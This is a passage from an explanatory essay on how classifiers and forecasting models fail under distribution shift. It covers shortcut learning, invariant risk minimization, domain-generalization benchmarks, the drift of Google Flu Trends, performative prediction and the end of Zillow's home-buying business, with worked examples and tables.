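A different training objective can help without any such photographs. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trains a model of what the images in each category look like, then assigns a new image to the category under which it is most probable. A model that has to account for the whole image cannot rely on ears alone. At the same accuracy on familiar kinds, these classifiers did better on new kinds than the ordinary classifiers from the BREEDS study. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. All of these models were trained from scratch on the familiar kinds, so earlier exposure to the new kinds cannot explain the result.

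### Does "unseen" still mean unseen?

Many recent classifiers start from a model trained on images and text from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best known of these models. CLIP converts an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each label and picks the label whose phrase is most similar to the image.

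The user can therefore add "rabbit" to the list without retraining the model. But if nobody adds it, "dog" or "cat" still has the highest similarity, so a changeable list does not by itself solve the open-set problem. Making the list very long isn't a simple solution either. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* cites evidence that adding more classes does not improve performance.

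Web training also makes it difficult to know which kinds are new to a model. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) adapts CLIP to judge how similar dogs look, then tests it on 25 "unseen" breeds. The adapted versions scored 34 to 38 points higher than the original CLIP on a 100-point scale for retrieving matching photographs of these breeds. The breeds were absent from the adaptation step, but CLIP's original web training data very probably included them. The same doubt applies to *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024), which adapts CLIP to some kinds in Entity-30 and tests it on others. A BREEDS split guarantees that the test kinds are new only if the model trained on nothing but the split's training kinds.

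Nobody outside OpenAI can check which test classes the original CLIP saw in training, because its training data are not public. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) notes that the data may include a wide range of these classes.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes retraining a model on a large public collection of web images after removing the images most similar to those in each test set. Accuracy fell most on sketches, by 11% of its previous value, followed by other artistic renditions, by 6%. Close matches in the training data therefore explain little of the model's success. But removing the photographs most similar to one papillon leaves many other papillons in the collection, so the experiment does not show how well the model would recognize a dog breed it had never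 seen.

Su and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though with much narrower pretraining. They started from a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, and none of the new kinds in ImageNet-25 belonged to those classes. Accuracy dropped by roughly 30 points, about the same as for a network trained from scratch, but pretraining made the network's confidence respond somewhat more to the new kinds. They did not test models trained on web images and text.

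Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 such models but define "unknown" differently. They argue that a fixed list of labels no longer describes what a web-trained model can recognise, so they count a concept as unknown to a model if the model fails to match it to a picture. Their test covers 560 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. A picture counts as recognised if its similarity to its own phrase exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they matched each of 2,000 ordinary images to the most similar of 553 phrases and chose a value that only about 5% of the resulting similarity scores exceed.

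Every model recognised fewer than 80% of the pictures in the full test and fewer than 60% in a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the full test, the average was 73.6% for models released in 2022, 62.9% for 2023 and 72.5% for 2025.

These figures probably overstate how often the models would choose a wrong label, because the threshold is strict and a picture can fall below it even when its own phrase is still the best match on the list. The harder subset contains pictures that an early CLIP model matched poorly to their phrases. Some may be difficult examples, but others may be irrelevant results from the web search that supplied many of the pictures. The test also cannot show that missing training data caused the failures, because the researchers define "unknown" by the failure itself.

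Web-trained models have clearer gaps in specialised subjects. *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments* (2026) reports a gap for distinctive marine and coastal classes. In microscopy, *MicroCLIP* (2026) reports that OpenAI's CLIP classified only 3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 98% for the MicroCLIP model, which was trained on microscope images. On cell lines held out of its training data, MicroCLIP's accuracy fell to 34%, while the best general-purpose model reached 8%. On new pairings of cell structures and cell lines, MicroCLIP's accuracy was 68%.

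## Correlations that hold only where the training data came from

A classifier that tells dogs from cats by their ears fails on papillons, a breed missing from its training data. A classifier can also fail on familiar animals when their surroundings change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier could label nearly all the photographs correctly by calling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it would then misclassify a cow on a beach.

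The green background is a shortcut feature, an input that predicts the outcome in the training setting but not in others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning result from relying on such features. They add that psychologists and educators know of related problems in animals and people, so the tendency may not be limited to machines.

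### Why training rewards any input that predicts

Suppose a model's predictions leave an error r, and an analyst considers adding b times another input Z, which averages zero. The expected squared error becomes

E[(r − bZ)²] = E[r²] − 2b·E[rZ] + b²·E[Z²].

If a model's remaining error is r, adding a variable Z with coefficient b makes the expected squared error E[(r − bZ)²]. This is lowest at b = E[rZ]/E[Z²], where it is E[rZ]²/E[Z²] lower than without Z. Adding Z therefore reduces this error whenever Z is correlated with r. As with the conditional mean, the reason for the correlation does not matter, nor does whether it will last.

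Training can favour a shortcut even when a stable input predicts the outcome perfectly. In a simplified version of an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the outcome is exactly a million times the stable input, and the shortcut input is a million times the outcome. A model needs a weight of a million to predict from the stable input, but only a millionth to predict from the shortcut. When many functions fit the training data equally well, common training procedures tend to pick one with small weights, so they would rely on the shortcut.

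### The better model in training becomes the worse one

Let Y be the severity of a patient's illness, measured from the average. X1 is a cause of the illness and has a variance of 1, and Y = X1 + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1. X2 is a score that nurses assign after seeing the patient, so it is an effect of the illness, and X2 = Y + noise, where this noise has a variance of 0.25. The example is from Arjovsky and colleagues, with the scale changed and the hospital story added.

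X1 alone estimates Y with an error variance of 1, and X2 is a measurement of Y with an error variance of 0.25. The best predictor weights each by the inverse of its error variance, in the ratio 1 to 4. This gives 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, with an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The best predictor from X1 alone is X1 itself, with an expected squared error of 1.

Now suppose that another hospital scores severity on a reversed scale, so that X2 = −Y + noise. Writing N1 for the noise in Y and N2 for the noise in X2, the error of the two-input predictor is

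Y − 0.2·X1 − 0.8·X2 = 1.6·X1 + 1.8·N1 − 0.8·N2.

Its expected square is 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. The predictor that uses only X1 still has an error of 1. The table adds two milder changes to X2 and a model that ignores both inputs.

| Setting | Both inputs | X1 alone | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| X2 has a noise variance of 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
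| X2 is unrelated to the illness | 3.08 | 1 | 2 |
| X2 is on a reversed scale | 5.96 | 1 | 2 |

The model that was five times better in training becomes about six times worse under the reversed scale, and does worse than using no inputs at all. The same can happen without a reversal, since the error rises to 3.08 when X2 merely stops carrying information. Small changes do less harm, and the noise variance of X2 has to grow sixfold before dropping X2 becomes the better choice.

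The failure is a concept shift, because the same pair of inputs now indicates a different severity. The new patients are still within the support of the training data, since X1 and X2 each have the same distribution as before and every combination of the two was possible in training. More training data from the first hospital would not help, because 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 is already the exact conditional mean there. Testing on held-out patients from that hospital would favour the model that later fails.

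X2 is still a useful input at the first hospital, where it removes 80% of the error. An analyst who will use the model only there should keep it.

### Animals at new camera locations

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how well image classifiers transfer to new backgrounds. The images came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so the background at each location stays nearly the same from picture to picture. Each location also has its own mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, the bush in front of it becomes a good predictor of "opossum".

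The dataset contains 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained on about 13,600 images from ten locations and tested on other images from those locations and on images from nine new ones. At the ten training locations, they took training images from even days of the month and test images from odd days, so both sets covered the same seasons. Because all the cameras were in one region, the same species appeared at the new locations.

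On whole images, the classifier mislabelled 19% of animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate at new locations was still more than twice that at familiar ones.

The background is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though cropped images still contain some of it. The locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The study does not identify which features the network used, so it is stronger evidence that the network failed to transfer than that it relied on any particular shortcut. The mix of species probably doesn't explain the gap, since the two test sets had similar species proportions overall.

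Collecting more pictures at the same locations helped little. Accuracy on cropped images from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. From trend lines fitted to each class, Beery and colleagues estimate that a class needs 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at familiar locations and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. The points scatter widely around these lines, so the factor of 20 is rough. Going from two to ten training locations also made little difference, though the researchers expect that many more than ten would narrow the gap.

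Detecting animals transferred better than classifying them. The detectors' scores fell from about 77 to 71 on a 100-point scale, and using short bursts of images almost closed the gap. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) builds on this difference by using a general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each new region on a small set of local labels. The camera-trap images are still used to test transfer between regions, and *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

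### A pneumonia model that linked asthma to lower risk

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program produced a readable rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying.

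Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 30% would die at home. The records show the 5% rate, so a model that minimises average error learns to predict it. If a hospital then sends these patients home because of the prediction, they lose the care that kept the rate at 5%, and 30% of them die.

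Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The developers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model also treated asthma as lowering risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it. They could have corrected the networks' treatment of asthma too, but they had no way to find similar patterns the networks had learned.

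Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model on records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each of the 46 inputs, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs, and a doctor can inspect and edit each curve or term. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the methods they compared, but it learned the same pattern for asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains this too.

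Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because they had received the same care as the training patients. Adding treatment as an input would help only if enough asthma patients had gone without intensive care. Deleting the asthma column might help, but the data also record wheezing, which could carry part of the same pattern. Hospitals usually can't run the decisive experiment, because withholding care at random would be unethical.

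Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) says it is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the usual care, which the records show, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without that care.

### Looking for relationships that hold in every setting

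In both cases, people could judge a correlation because they knew something about hospitals or cameras. Invariant learning is meant to identify stable relationships from the data instead. It uses training examples from several settings, such as several hospitals, to find a predictor that works equally well in all of them. A shortcut should be detectable because its relationship to the outcome varies between settings.

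Pooling the data does not achieve this. Suppose nine in ten training patients come from the first hospital in the earlier example and the rest from the hospital with the reversed scale. Least squares on the pooled data gives 0.60·X1 + 0.50·X2, with an error of 0.32 at the first hospital and 3.10 at the second. Minimising the worst error across settings isn't a general solution either, because it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the settings' errors, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove.

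Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same final predictor is best in every setting. With squared error, this means that the average outcome for a given value of the representation must be the same in every setting. Unlike X2, X1 meets this condition in the example, because patients with the same X1 have the same average severity at both hospitals.

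Searching for such a representation directly is difficult, so the practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. If f is the predictor and Rₑ its expected loss in setting e, training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that setting. If it would, f is not the best predictor there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

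For 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, the derivative is 0 at the first hospital but 5.12 at the second, which gives a penalty of about 26λ. Only two weighted sums of X1 and X2 have no penalty at either hospital: X1 alone and the predictor that always gives zero. X1 has the lower ordinary loss, so with a large enough λ the method produces a predictor close to X1.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits they had coloured red or green. The task is to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label at most 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training setting and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

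Ordinary training reached 87% accuracy in the training settings but only 17% on the test images, where guessing would get 50%. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 71% in training and 67% on the test. A network trained on grey versions of the images, which couldn't use colour as a shortcut, did better still on the test, with 73%. People therefore don't need a method for discovering a shortcut when they already know what it is and can remove it.

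### What invariant learning assumes

The method assumes some relationship between the inputs and the outcome holds in every setting, including the ones where people will later use the model. It also assumes the training settings differ enough to reveal the shortcuts. If cows stood in pastures in 85% of the photographs from every country in the data, the green background would look as stable as the shape of the animal. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because all the parts have the same correlations.

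Arjovsky and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, invariance across the training settings extends to new ones, but only for linear models and with many settings. For 100 inputs and a 10-dimensional representation, the theorem requires about 100 settings. They call this requirement pessimistic because two settings were enough on Colored MNIST. They have no comparable proof for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

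Later theoretical work found further weaknesses in invariant risk minimization. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that almost satisfies the method's penalty and matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on inputs far from the training settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss the stable relationship even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new settings.

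### Tests against ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods for predicting in unseen settings. One was IRM, which both researchers had helped create. Others gave more weight to settings with large errors or made the network's features look alike across settings. The tests covered seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and the camera-trap pictures. In each test, the researchers trained on all settings but one and measured accuracy on the one left out. They trained 45,900 networks in total, including repetitions.

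The researchers tried three ways of choosing each method's constants, such as λ. The table gives accuracy in the hidden settings.

| Data used to choose the constants | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training settings | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
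| Each training setting left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the hidden setting | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose its constants using examples from the hidden setting, which are not available when predicting for a new setting. Choosing the constants with held-out examples from the training settings can give the wrong values. When colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of those examples, a network that relies on colour scores higher than one that relies on shape, so choosing by score favours a weak IRM penalty.

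Results on the camera-trap pictures were similar. Ordinary training reached 47.2%, IRM 47.9% and the best method 49.3% (standard error 1.4 points). Beery and colleagues had already tried making features from different locations hard to tell apart, but this brought no improvement.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that these methods can work. Each method assumes a particular kind of stability that nobody can test in advance, so its success depends on the problem. The two researchers attribute the strong performance of ordinary training partly to larger networks, careful tuning and random alterations of the training images. These alterations can remove a shortcut by chance. For example, turning some images grey makes colour less useful.

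The datasets limit what the comparison shows about shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that none of them except Colored MNIST contains a deliberate shortcut that reverses in the test. Most of them test whether a classifier can handle a new style or place, such as cartoons after training on photographs. A method designed to ignore shortcuts offers little benefit if the training data contain none.

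*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) addresses this by adding artificial shortcuts to medical data. The specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, they performed well below a model trained on the data without the shortcut.

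### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results show some gains over ordinary training but do not overturn the 2020 finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as hard to beat, and notes that researchers have seen the same pattern on other benchmarks. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also reports that many specialised methods bring no consistent improvement in fair comparisons, but that combining several models often helps substantially. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), the benefit of IRM depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the shortcut is, which limits its advantage in practice.

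*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) trains models on patient records from several sources to predict a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. It adds a penalty when predictions are systematically too high or too low for one of the sources. In a boosted-tree model, the penalty reduced squared error by about 1% on four new datasets and by about 3% on records from a children's intensive care unit. The paper considers even these small improvements substantial, but they are far smaller than the gain from IRM on Colored MNIST, where researchers had built in a shortcut that reversed in the test data.

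*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports a larger gain. It tests nine methods for data that combine, for example, video and sound. On first-person videos of kitchen activities, ordinary training reached 59.8% and a specialised method called MBCD reached 64.9%. The best general-purpose model, which had no training on these videos, reached only 39.7%, although such models did very well when only the visual style changed. A five-point gain on one dataset does not show that the method would help elsewhere.

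Large pretrained models have also changed researchers' goals. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes a move away from extracting stable features from the training settings. Newer methods are designed to preserve what a model learned in pretraining while adapting it to the task.

Son, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) that the usual invariance penalties can harm models such as CLIP. These penalties push a network to discard information about the setting, such as whether an image is a sketch or a photograph, even when it can help classify the image. The researchers instead train the model to recognise the setting better while keeping this information separate from its choice of label. They report significant improvements over existing methods, especially on datasets that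 differ more from CLIP's training data.

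## When the relationship itself changes over time

The shortcuts in the previous section failed when a model was used at a new hospital or with a new camera. A relationship can also change over time in the same setting, as when the grid operator's customers install air conditioning. Forecasters often call this form of concept shift "concept drift".

The change can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A new electricity tariff can alter demand overnight, and after a sudden change like this, all the older records are misleading. When the change is gradual, as when air conditioning spreads over years, records are more misleading the older they are. Demand at a given temperature also drops on public holidays and recovers afterwards, every year. With a recurring change like this, old records become useful again, and adding the calendar as an input can make the relationship stable.

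### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from web searches with a delay of about a day.

The developers began with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and made no assumptions about which ones concerned flu. For each query, they calculated its share of all searches, week by week, in nine regions. They then fitted a line of the form

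logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + error,

where I is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of searches, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query received a score for how well its estimates correlated with the official figures in weeks left out of the fit, averaged over the regions. The developers added up the searches for the highest-scoring queries and found that the top 45 worked best together. The final model was a single line fitted to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. On 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

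With so many candidates, some queries will match the flu by chance. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle (2021) notes that if 10,000 irrelevant variables are tested at a significance level of 0.0001, one passes on average. At the same level, 50 million irrelevant queries would produce 5,000 false matches. Google made the test harder to pass by requiring each query to fit all nine regions. Castle argues that a strict enough threshold can control this problem even with very large datasets.

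However, a stricter threshold would not remove every misleading query. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best-scoring queries, though not among the 45 that Google used. It correlated with flu because the American basketball season falls in winter, as flu usually does, rather than by chance. Testing on the held-out weeks could not expose such queries either, because flu followed the same seasons in those weeks.

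### The missed pandemic of 2009

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, compared the model's estimates with the official figures. The correlation fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 between late March and early August 2009.

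Searches about complications of flu made up 42% of the search volume in the model. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less often, relative to the number of flu visits, than they had before. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the visits closely. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer. They also note that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, so what the official figures measured may have changed too.

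In the second wave, from August to December, the correlation recovered to 0.92, but the typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so a model's estimates can correlate well with actual flu levels even when they are far too low.

Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new version used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of its volume, up from 8% in the old version. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, but Google had included that wave in the training data, so the correlation shows a good fit, not a successful forecast.

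### Two years of overestimates

The new model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figures.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the size of whole outbreaks by estimating how many visits to expect without an epidemic and adding up the excess. The table shows national results for the version of the model in use at the time.

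| Outbreak | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess as a share of the official excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| 2012–13 season | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

In the 2012–13 season, the weekly estimates still had an R² of 0.90 against the official figures. Searches rose and fell with the flu as before, but the same share of searches now corresponded to far fewer visits.

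Google's engineers blamed alarming news coverage, which can lead healthy people to search for flu. The original developers had warned of this risk. But the overestimates lasted for two years, and the 2009 version had handled earlier flu scares without similar errors.

Changes to Google's search engine are another possible cause. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone who searched for flu to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of sick people. The long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement, and searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and flu closely tracked the model's errors. This evidence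 is circumstantial. Google never published the full list of search terms the model used, so outside researchers had to look for likely ones with a public tool that covered only national data.

### Comparing the model with last week's official figure

Google Flu Trends made predictable errors. If its estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, and this could be seen in the official figures after a short delay. While the 2009 version was in live use, its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a regression on earlier CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.23 for a model that combined those inputs with Google's estimates.

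Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. This comparison somewhat favours the rule because the researchers used the CDC's final, revised figures. With the figures as first published, where available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

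Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that simple rules can beat complex models when conditions change quickly. Castle replies that adaptability matters, not simplicity. If the average level of an outcome suddenly jumps, a model fitted to the old level will be wrong by about the size of the jump every week until someone refits it. A forecast that copies the latest value makes that error once and then starts from the new level. One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' results supports Castle's view. Copying the figure from a year earlier, which is just as simple but adapts slowly, gave an average error of 0.73.

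Complex models can be adaptive too. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that used the official figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), written partly by Google staff, also added past flu rates to a model based on searches. Search data therefore still contained useful information about flu, but the fixed formula for converting searches into doctor visits had become wrong. Google shut the service down in 2015.

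### Ecosystems that respond differently in later years

Google Flu Trends depended on human habits and on a product that Google kept changing. Relationships in nature can also shift, especially when a model lacks some of the causes. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for predicting the exchange of water and carbon between land and air. Its data are hourly measurements from 207 towers between 2015 and 2022, with 13 inputs such as air temperature, sunlight and satellite measures of vegetation. These inputs do not fully capture soil properties or the plants beneath the tree canopy, which also affect the exchange.

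The benchmark has three tests. In the time test, models train on data up to 2018 and predict later years at the same towers. The other two tests use towers left out of training, chosen at random in one test and from the warmest places in the other.

To measure covariate shift, the researchers trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. It did worst in the test of change over time, where the inputs had changed very little. To measure concept shift, they reweighted the test data to match the mix of inputs in training and calculated how much a model's error still rose. The table shows these increases.

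| Quantity predicted | Later years | New towers | Warmest towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water loss | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Carbon uptake by plants | 14% | 17% | 2% |
| Net carbon exchange | 9% | 9% | 3% |

Extrapolation in time therefore mostly involved a changed relationship rather than changed inputs. For water loss, however, the relationship changed more at the warmest towers than over time, and for carbon uptake the order depends on the method. When Fries and colleagues matched both datasets to a shared mix of inputs, carbon-uptake error rose by 12% for later years and 11% for new towers.

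The increases may also include effects other than concept shift, since some places and periods are noisier than others, which raises the error even if the average relationship is the same. Predicting later years was still the easiest task overall. For water loss, the best model's median error was 0.039 mm per hour in later years, 0.047 at new towers and 0.056 at the warmest towers.

### How much history to keep

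Analysts usually handle a changing relationship by refitting the model regularly on recent data. They then have to choose a window, meaning how far back the training data go. A longer window provides more examples, which reduces the effect of noise, but some of those examples are outdated.

Suppose the grid operator has already allowed for temperature, and the remaining average demand rises by 0.1 gigawatts a week. Each week's figure also contains noise with a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts. The operator estimates next week's average demand as the mean of the last w weeks. Noise contributes 2²/w to the expected squared error of this estimate. The data are on average (w + 1)/2 weeks old, so the estimate is too low by 0.1 × (w + 1)/2. The total is

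4/w + [0.1 × (w + 1)/2]².

| Window | Error from noise | Error from outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 weeks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 weeks | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 26 weeks | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 52 weeks | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

A nine-week window is best here. If demand rose ten times as fast, the best window would be two weeks, and if it did not rise at all, the whole record would be best. Next week's own noise adds another 4 to the error of any forecast, which brings the total for a one-week window to about 8, twice the unavoidable minimum. Castle likewise notes that copying the latest value adapts at once but doubles the variance of the error.

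The best window length also depends on the kind of change. After a sudden jump, a 52-week average takes a year to catch up, while a nine-week average takes nine weeks. But a short window can be harmful when changes recur. At the start of winter, the last nine weeks may contain no cold days, so a model fitted only to them would have to extrapolate to temperatures that older records cover well.

The choice also mattered in flu forecasting. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested a continually refitted model with and without Google's estimates. Adding the estimates reduced the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the window.

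Retraining also has to wait until the outcomes are known. Flu figures are available within two weeks, but a lender may not learn for years whether a borrower will repay a loan.

### When people respond to a policy

Sometimes a relationship changes because someone acts on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, about the statistical models governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in these models described how people had behaved in the past, such as how much households spent at a given income. Lucas argued that this behaviour depends on people's expectations, including what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the relationships the government relied on when choosing it.

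One of Lucas's examples was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. When prices rise faster than expected, firms may mistake the general rise for higher demand for their own products and hire more workers. With invented numbers, suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. If inflation has varied around 2% for years and people expect 2%, the past data follow the line 7 − 0.5 × inflation. A regression on these data would predict 4% unemployment at 6% inflation.

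A government that relies on this prediction and raises inflation to 6% gets 4% unemployment at first. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%. The data now follow the line unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation, and the government has higher inflation with no more jobs than before. The regression accurately described the past, and it would have kept forecasting well if nobody had used it to change policy.

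Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short term, but denied that this made them suitable for judging new policies. He wanted economists to model how people make decisions, assuming that people's goals and the available technology change less than their expectations do. Economists still disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice, because a small change in policy may barely alter what people expect.

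### Predictions that change their own outcomes

In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave a general mathematical account of this problem, which they called performative prediction. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that occurs when people use that model. The expected loss is

E[ loss(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

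Ordinary training fits the model's parameters, θ, to a fixed distribution. Here θ affects both the predictions and the data, so the model that best fits the old data may not fit the data that arise once it is in use.

Suppose a navigation app predicts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the app predicts θ minutes, the trip takes 60 − 0.5θ minutes on average. Past trips took 50 minutes, so the app predicts 50. Many drivers then choose other roads, and the trip takes 35. After retraining, the app predicts 35, drivers return, and the trip takes 42.5. The next round gives 38.75, and later rounds approach 40. A prediction of 40 is stable because the trip then takes 40 minutes on average.

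Repeated retraining does not always converge. If drivers react more strongly, so that the trip takes 100 − 1.5θ minutes, 40 is still a stable prediction. But if the first prediction is 50, the successive travel times are 25, 62.5 and 6.25 minutes, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data's response to the model is smaller than a limit set by the shape of the loss function. With squared error in this example, the limit is 1, so retraining converges when the response is 0.5 but not when it is 1.5.

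A stable prediction can still do harm. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may then cause the default. The prediction would then look accurate in the bank's records. Acting on the pneumonia model's predictions for asthma patients, by contrast, would have made those predictions wrong.

### The closure of Zillow's home-buying business

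Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell. To make an offer, it had to forecast a home's sale price several months ahead. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

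Zillow's explanation was that home prices had been much harder to forecast than it expected. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that expanding the business further would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. When Zillow paused new purchases a few weeks earlier, it had instead blamed a shortage of capacity to renovate and process the homes it already had.

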